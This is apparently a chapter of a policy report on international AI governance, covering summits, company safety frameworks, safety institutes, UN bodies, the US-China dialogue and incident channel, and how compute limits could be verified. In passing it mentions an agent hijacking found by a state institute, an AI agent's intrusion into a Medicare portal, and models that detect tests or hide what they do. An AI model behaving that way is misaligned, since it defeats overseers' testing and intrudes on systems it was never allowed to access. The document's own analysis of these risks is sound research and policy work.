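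Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, with nearly opposite complaints. The British government thought the text included too little about national security and about how global governance would work in practice. Vance, who led the American delegation, warned against regulation in his speech. Both countries signed in New Delhi, as did China, so the United States and China can evidently agree on a document that requires almost nothing of them. The New Delhi declaration consisted of voluntary measures, including a charter on making AI more widely available, and security was one of its seven themes.

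A smaller agreement at Bletchley Park probably mattered more than any of the declarations. Several governments and leading companies agreed that state institutes should test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had still not given the institutes early access to their models, but later that year the British and American institutes tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with three more companies in May 2026. Companies now routinely let state institutes test models before release, which was rare before the summit, but they can still refuse.

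### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American laboratories, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

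The best count comes from METR. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it had found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu, Mistral AI, Samsung and IBM were among the eight without one.

The summit can be credited with fewer than 12 of the frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. That leaves at most nine companies that acted because of the commitments. Some of them, such as Naver and G42, had no obvious other reason to publish, since no law in their home countries required a framework and few customers were asking for one.

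Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. The Seoul commitments make no exception for a company whose rivals continue anyway, so Anthropic's conditional promise to delay and OpenAI's clause about rivals are both difficult to reconcile with them. Neither company faced any consequences under the commitments, which provide for no inspections or penalties.

California has since turned the Seoul promise into law, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also requires a framework. A count made today would therefore probably be higher, but it would partly measure compliance with the California law and the EU code.

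### The network of safety institutes

Governments also agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members compare testing methods, run joint tests and publish what they learn about measurement. The network has no authority over companies, but one member, the EU's AI Office, can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

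One joint test examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore led it, and all ten members except the United States took part. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts that covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers.

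The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the gap depended on the kind of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so the testers recommended clearer instructions for human reviewers and translations that take account of local culture. A country whose people speak Telugu therefore cannot rely on an English test done elsewhere. Combining national efforts helped here because no single institute had speakers of all ten languages. The exercise did not oblige anyone to repair the models.

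Companies sometimes act on what individual institutes find. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found a way to hijack its ChatGPT agent, and that the company fixed the weakness within one business day. It also fixed weaknesses that the British institute had found. OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to make these repairs, so they do not show how a company would react if an institute advised it to cancel a release.

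The institutes have changed their names as their governments' priorities have changed. The British one replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, and observers took this as a sign that it would not address bias or free speech. The American one dropped "safety" four months later and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026. The network, which the United Kingdom coordinates, has also had a new name since December 2025: the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

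Both the British and the American institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, so they have retreated less than their new names suggest. The change in the American institute's mission is more serious. The Commerce Department wants it to represent American interests abroad and guard against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. With a member that has this mission, the network of institutes can agree on how to measure a danger but is unlikely to agree on how much danger to accept.

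China is the most important absentee. It was not a founding member, although Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Without China's help, other institutes can test these models only after release, as the British institute did with Kimi K3, but a warning would be most useful before release.

### Agreeing on facts and on research

Governments that disagree about rules may still agree on what AI can do and which problems need research. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, summarises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Time reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

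The report has nevertheless influenced laws in both of the leading AI countries. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July 2026 in which policy experts, speaking anonymously, said that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law and guides the work of tracking those risks. Tanner and colleagues add that California's incident-reporting rules also draw on the report. Shared categories would make incident reports from the two countries easier to compare, though they fall far short of common rules.

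The UN has set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all world regions. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, in a resolution that also established an annual dialogue among governments. American policy had changed by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

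The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time governments have the evidence they need to act, it may be too late. The co-chairs made no recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence.

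Much of this duplicates the International AI Safety Report, but governments from every region chose the panel's members, so governments without a frontier developer may trust it more. The panel also gave more weight to their concerns, and found that countries fall behind when they lack the capacity to influence how AI develops, even if they have access to it.

The Singapore Consensus is about what to research. Singapore's government convened scientists, companies and state institutes in May 2026, a year after a first meeting, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The list of contributors also includes people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and a research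 academy under China's industry ministry, but nobody from the American institute.

Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience to the 2025 edition's three fields: risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. Growing misuse had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. They also gave priority to tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and to safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models.

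They argue that competitors can share such research at "little to no competitive cost", at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. This is more optimistic than the "safety-capability paradox" of Blomquist and colleagues. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because several of the priorities, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and reporting cyber incidents, would not make anyone's model more powerful. The optimism is less convincing for alignment methods, which are also on the list.

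Bengio and colleagues describe their text as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and it commits no company to fund the research it recommends. They also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers therefore lack incentives as well as knowledge. Agreement on research priorities cannot create those incentives.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

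One of these efforts, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, is meant to be binding. The Council, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated it with other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and opened it for signature in September 2024. According to the Council, parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, let people challenge decisions made with AI, and allow for bans on certain uses.

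The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. Because the EU is not a member state, all three of the required member-state ratifications are still missing.

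Even in force, the convention would do little about catastrophic risks. Its parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only when tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under that exception, it might cover the intrusion into the Medicare portal, which involved health data, but probably not a laboratory experiment that went wrong without affecting outsiders. China has not signed the convention.

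The EU also took on few new obligations. When it ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act. For the EU, ratification is mainly a promise to other countries not to go back on rules it already has, which might matter because it has just postponed some of them.

In an analysis reported by Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but for now governments mainly use it to show what they stand for. Signing improves their reputation without requiring much of them. Signing does have some legal effect, because under the law of treaties a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies.

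Ratification often needs a parliamentary vote and new laws, which partly explains the delay. Portfolio adds a more political reason. Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet regularly to judge how well members comply. They could not impose sanctions, but over time their interpretations might extend the convention beyond what some governments intended when they signed.

### The Global Dialogue and the Security Council

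The UN's annual dialogue is the only forum on AI governance that is open to all 193 member states and has a mandate from the General Assembly. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations, with more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

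The session ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreement that governments had to accept or reject. The co-chairs saw views starting to converge in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists among them the promise of AI for development, if countries weigh it against the risks, and persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills. CADE also mentions human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation as recurring themes. Civil society groups wanted firmer language, and in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* they ask for "red lines", including a ban on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

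Most governments did not come to the Geneva session because of catastrophic risk. In the consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes a similar pattern in the speeches. Many delegations called for some coordination but said very little about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace and security. Universal access to the technology was the recurring theme, and according to the post, it could lead to commitments.

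This is a reasonable priority for a country without a frontier developer, which can do little about a laboratory in California but can train its own regulators. But it means the majority in the UN may not press the United States and China to limit dangerous systems. Treaties on access to AI and on its dangers would involve different bargains, though one deal might combine them, as the Montreal Protocol combined limits on ozone-depleting chemicals with payments to help developing countries comply.

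The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not authorised any session after that. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, as saying that agreement among all 193 states is "almost impossible". Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that she proposes that smaller groups of countries act before a global framework exists.

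Groups of countries are forming, but not around safety. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western country had signed, and saw the agreement as more about appearances than commitments. The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and minerals.

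The Security Council is the only UN body that could in principle impose rules on every state, because its decisions bind all members. But any of its permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision. The Council first discussed AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* reports that a European diplomat told Reuters the briefing was meant to draw attention to the practical risks of AI slipping out of control. The diplomat also wondered whether interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war.

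The industry speakers asked for more than most of the governments. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei called for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and cross-border emergency mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and to limit cooperation to sharing best practices.

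Neither report mentions a decision by the Council. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems* quotes Trump telling the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump and Xi held more concrete talks at the White House that week, without the other members of the Council.

### Steps towards a treaty or a substitute for one

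Supporters of these efforts can argue that binding agreements often begin with weak ones, and the ozone treaties are their best precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised little more than to do research and exchange information. Two years later, they agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. The framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose for AI follows the same plan. Similarly, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) advised the UN to treat its first two Dialogues as one continuous process and to use the months between them to consolidate whatever governments had begun to agree on.

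The AI record supports this argument as far as knowledge is concerned. A treaty on dangerous models would need tests that several countries trust and a common vocabulary for risks and incidents. Neither existed in 2023, and the institutes and expert reports have since provided a good part of both. This took few people and little money, and the work continued while governments disagreed over the summit declarations.

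The habits of cooperation that a treaty needs have developed much less evenly. China endorsed the texts in Paris and New Delhi and now presents itself as a champion of the UN, but it remains outside the network of institutes. The United States helped to found that network but then distanced itself from most of the other efforts. It refused to sign in Paris, voted against the UN panel and sent a junior delegation to Geneva. The ozone negotiators also had an advantage, because chemical companies had substitutes for the harmful products within reach and a limit did not threaten their business. AI companies have no safe substitute for being ahead of their competitors.

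Sceptics suspect that the declarations take the place of binding rules. Their strongest evidence is the Council of Europe's convention, because 20 signatories get credit for a treaty that none of them has ratified. Kratsios's speech also supports them, because he presented the exchange of best practices as the alternative to a global regulator, not as preparation for one. A government that holds this view can attend every meeting without moving closer to a treaty.

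Without the summits, there would most likely still have been no treaty, and no joint tests either. There is little sign that Washington or Beijing was ready to accept limits on frontier AI at any point since 2023. The voluntary Seoul commitments also did not stop legislators in California and Brussels from making similar promises compulsory.

So far, the non-binding steps have contributed more to national and European law than to a treaty. They have given careful governments better tests and a model for their rules, both useful even without negotiations. They have not given the United States or China a reason to accept a limit that the other might ignore. The next thing to watch is incident reporting. Amodei asked for it in the Security Council, and several jurisdictions already require it at home. If governments cannot agree on a common form for reporting accidents by the time the Dialogue's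 mandate runs out in May 2027, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

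## What have the United States and China agreed, and what would make limits hold?

An international limit on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models. The two governments have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. They have agreed that people should control certain military decisions and that each side should warn the other about serious incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on the models its companies may train or release.

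### From Woodside to Shenzhen

Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times describes the meeting as the first high-level discussion between the two countries about the dangers of AI. Xi seemed serious about an emergency channel, and the two leaders authorised further talks.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. This account may be one-sided, since every official the newspaper names is American.

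In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Both also remained free to use AI for tasks that lead up to the decision, such as interpreting radar signals. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested.

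Officials in both capitals became alarmed in spring 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its strong hacking abilities. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the newspaper that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". That reaction gives China a reason to talk, but also a reason to speed up its own AI development.

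Experts disagree about how much China would give up by accepting limits on frontier models. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says the Chinese see several AI races and care most about spreading AI through their economy. If he is right, a limit on the largest models would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. Remler thinks China trails because it lacks computing power, so it might want the largest models too as soon as it could build them.

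In September the United States and China formally agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, which the White House announced on 25 September. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had led a first round of talks on AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that these talks were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

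Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He is still almost the only source for what they agreed.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
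| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel | A bilateral channel |
| Agenda for November | Testing of models before release and human judgement, according to Bessent | Neither item in the public summary of September |
| Shenzhen meeting | No major military operation without a person involved, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control |

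The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue and the channel differ mainly in wording. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, kept the older term. The difference would matter in a treaty, because lawyers could read a rule on "super intelligence" as covering either every chatbot or only systems far beyond human ability, which do not exist yet.

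Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in substance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no restriction on military systems. VOA found no written statement from either side that included the military understanding, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not yet released its own summary.

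Bessent has described the understanding in two ways, saying once that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and once that they should take part in any "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The second might let a commander approve an offensive and leave the choice of thousands of targets to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which version applies or how anyone would monitor it.

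Both militaries also have a reason to interpret the understanding loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An officer given three seconds to approve a strike would comply with the understanding's wording but have little control over the decision.

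### The November round and the channel

It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next round should cover developers' duties before they release a system. Neither government is known to have published any result since. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

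On 17 November EconoTimes reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. There is no public sign that anyone has used it.

Some delay is normal. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that Chinese negotiators had lacked time in September and had left the specifics for November. It proposed that the two sides first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and then settle what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. So people close to the Chinese side, as well as Americans, want the missing details.

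Military hotlines between the two countries have been unreliable, however. In August 2022 Beijing suspended its hotline with Washington because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government can easily stop answering a hotline to show anger, and is most likely to do so during a crisis. Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to work on crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

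### What an incident channel needs

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could share information about serious AI incidents, both would need rules requiring major AI companies to report them to their own governments. California has such a rule, but the reports go to the state, so the federal government would learn of many incidents only if a company volunteered them or California passed them on. The Chinese government has more power to demand reports, but people who fear punishment may still hide accidents from it.

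The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and experts differ on what it should be. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent that enters websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare intrusion had happened in China, Washington would have owed Beijing a notice under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's, because the agent did little damage.

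A low threshold might produce too many notices, given how many organisations OpenAI alone had to warn in 2026. Officials who receive several notices a week may treat the next one as routine, even if it concerns a power grid. With a high threshold, a government would often learn of a failure only after the damage. Governments could avoid both problems by grading incidents, with monthly lists for minor ones and immediate calls for the worst. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes informing both leaders quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

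Other fields have tested devices of this kind. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes international health rules that require governments to report certain outbreaks within fixed times, and the common scale for nuclear accidents that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries. Officials who share a scale need not argue about terms during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to grade, because one failure may begin as a hacking problem and end as a biological one. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments write down in advance what they would do in specific scenarios and file these plans with a public authority. Washington and Beijing could exchange a few such plans without creating a new institution.

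The channel also needs people with the technical knowledge to understand a notice and the authority to act on it. Otherwise a notice could stall with the wrong officials, as OpenAI's warning did inside the Australian government.

Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an American company's agents entered Chinese infrastructure by accident, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt call through the channel could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed the explanation, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Washington might have to support its account with the agents' logs, which could reveal how the company tests its models or which weaknesses the agents found. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well both sides protect such information.

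The channel is even harder to use for deliberate misuse. In 2025, for example, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state group had used its model for espionage, so a notice to Beijing would have gone to the suspected government. The channel is better suited to accidents and to attacks by criminals whom both governments want to stop.

Even if the channel worked perfectly, companies could train any model they liked, and the two governments would keep their promise as long as they reported the failures. They can also report only the incidents that someone detects, and detection is least certain in the most dangerous case, when a capable system hides what it is doing. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe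 it can still catch up. The channel would contribute to later limits mainly by creating a shared record of incidents, from which both sides could learn what needs limiting.

### What outsiders can check

A limit is worth accepting only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it, especially when both would prefer joint restraint but fear being the only one to hold back. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine how a suspicious state could check compliance with several possible agreements. They are fairly optimistic about verifying rules for large data centres, though some of the tools need further research.

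How good the checks must be depends on the penalty for cheating. Suppose that a secret breach is worth G to a state if nobody notices, that discovery costs it L, and that inspectors detect a breach with probability q. Cheating does not pay if

q > G/(G + L)

If G, the gain from an undetected breach, is 3 and L, the loss from being caught, is 1, inspectors need to catch more than 75 per cent of breaches to deter them. If L rises to 9, catching more than 25 per cent is enough. A severe penalty can therefore make up for weak inspections. But the formula leaves out time. A state that discovers a breach after its rival has finished the forbidden system can punish the rival but cannot undo the result.

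Advanced chips are the most promising thing to check, because only a few factories can make them and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands or more. Inspectors could compare factory records with the chips they find in data centres. This would be harder for smuggled chips, such as the Nvidia ones that recently turned up in a Chinese data centre, and for chips that China makes itself, which foreigners could not count without visiting its factories. The longer the two sides wait, the more chips there will be whose history nobody can reconstruct.

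Large data centres are hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need no permission, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and financial intelligence, from inspections that need the host's consent and methods that rely on special features in the chips. Satellite images can reveal a building that uses as much electricity as a city, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

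To find that out, inspectors have to check the computation itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes the following procedure:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors collect a random sample of chips and read their fingerprints.
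4. On computers that both sides trust, they repeat short pieces of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints.
5. A fingerprint that no declared run explains is evidence of a hidden one.

Inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking a random sample of chips. If the run used 1 per cent of a country's chips and each of those chips had recorded a fingerprint of it, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The method depends on accurate records, though, and existing chips were not built for it. A government with physical access to a chip for months may also learn to falsify its records.

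*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent ways to detect breaches: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device that inspectors could attach from outside, and three methods that work through people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If each method caught only 30 per cent of breaches and they failed independently, all six together would catch about 88 per cent. If any trick that defeated one method defeated them all, the figure would stay at 30 per cent. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined opponents.

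| What a rule might cover | How outsiders could check | What could escape | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory records, customs data, counts on site | Smuggled chips and output of factories closed to inspectors | Military purchases and company plans |
| Large data centres | Satellites, electricity use, visits | Chips spread over many small sites | Weak points that an attacker could use |
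| Size of training runs | Chip records and repeated samples of training | Runs below the threshold; training disguised as ordinary use | Parameters, data and training methods |
| A model's abilities | Tests by both sides | Abilities that the testers miss or the model conceals | Dangerous knowledge and security flaws |
| Use of open-weight models | Hardly any method | Nearly everything | Few |

Limits on the size of training runs also become outdated quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a fixed ceiling would allow developers to train a model that would need eight times as much computing power today. Negotiators would have to lower the ceiling regularly or limit models' capabilities instead, which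 are harder to measure. Developers now also improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and much of this work looks like ordinary use to an inspector.

Protecting secrets may be harder than finding violations. American companies do not want Chinese inspectors near their model parameters, and China would suspect that any American device contained a backdoor. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that chips it made for China could be tracked or switched off remotely, which the company denied. Both sides would have to design the inspection equipment together, publish the designs, and choose at random which devices to install and which to take apart. If a frontier company's security is so poor that spies can already read everything, inspections would expose little more.

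### Two treaties and the reasons they worked or failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing the treaty and employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected that the plant was the source but could not prove it, and a Russian president admitted it only in 1992.

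Governments later negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of American companies and laboratories. An AI agreement would raise the same two objections.

The Shenzhen understanding is even weaker than the convention, which at least had an agreed text. The convention has had some success. Few states have built the weapons it bans since 1975, and the ban makes it harder for governments to recruit scientists to work on them. The Soviet case shows only that a promise without checks does not bind the rival a state fears most.

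The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, addressed both cheating and refusal to join. It restricted trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and later in some products containing them, so countries that stayed out lost markets rather than gaining them. Once many countries belonged, staying out became expensive, and every UN member state eventually joined.

Scientists could check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the atmosphere, without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Limits on AI training could not be checked this way, because a training run leaves no such trace in the air.

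For AI, the nearest equivalent of the trade measures would be a rule that countries controlling the chip supply sell advanced chips only to members who admit inspectors. The United States designs most of these chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced machines that print them. The United States now uses this control to keep China behind, and China's foreign and commerce ministries have both protested against the new restrictions of 16 November. If access to chips depended on membership instead, it could reward China for accepting limits. Trump has already suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

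This bargain can work only for a limited time, because China will want foreign chips less as its own improve. The ozone treaty was also helped by customs checks and cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals, both of which AI lacks.

Biological weapons are not a closer parallel. They have never been very useful to armies, while AI is valuable to armies and nearly every industry, so states would be more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement. Frontier AI is easier to find than a germ laboratory because it needs huge data centres, but a thief can carry away a finished model on a few disks. An AI agreement would therefore need better verification than the ozone treaty had at first, and much heavier penalties than the Biological Weapons Convention has ever had. The United States and China would find it difficult to impose heavy penalties on each other because they depend on each other's trade. Their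 current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### Who has to take part

The Montreal Protocol came into force once at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Under a similar rule for computing power, the United States alone would have met the two-thirds requirement, but an agreement without China would leave out the rival that American officials worry about most. The estimate covers only part of the world's AI chips and is over a year old, but it is consistent with the roughly sixteenfold lead of the top American laboratories over Chinese ones.

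For AI, therefore, the share that a treaty covers matters less than whether anyone outside it could reach the frontier before its members noticed. At present the United States and China are indispensable. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply chips and the equipment to make them, would have to join soon afterwards, as would countries such as Malaysia where foreign companies rent data centres. Otherwise a company could move a forbidden training run to a third country. If models well behind the frontier can cause a catastrophe, many more countries would have to join, and an agreement verified only by the United States and China would fail even if both complied fully.

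The United States and China would also have to agree on what an equal limit means. Suppose American developers have 16 units of computing power and Chinese developers have 1. If both halve their computing power, the United States keeps its sixteenfold lead and China gives up hope of catching up. If both accept a ceiling of 4 units, American developers lose three-quarters of their computing power, while Chinese developers could quadruple theirs. No formula for chips alone can satisfy both countries, so the deal would need to include something else, such as shared medical uses or access to foreign chips under inspection.

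Uncertainty about the danger makes the bargain even harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system would become uncontrollable, so each government can tell itself that one more model is probably safe. A somewhat arbitrary ceiling chosen by both sides could work better than a scientific search for the right one, because each would at least know what the other had promised.

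Two governments can keep each other's secrets better than 193 can, and they can change a ceiling quickly when the technology advances. Washington and Beijing also already have a dialogue, but they disagree about what it should become. According to Stan, Kratsios wrote after the September summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese commentary on the November agenda calls for other countries to be heard, and China has proposed an AI organisation of its own. Other governments may also ask why two countries that created the danger should decide who else may have the technology.

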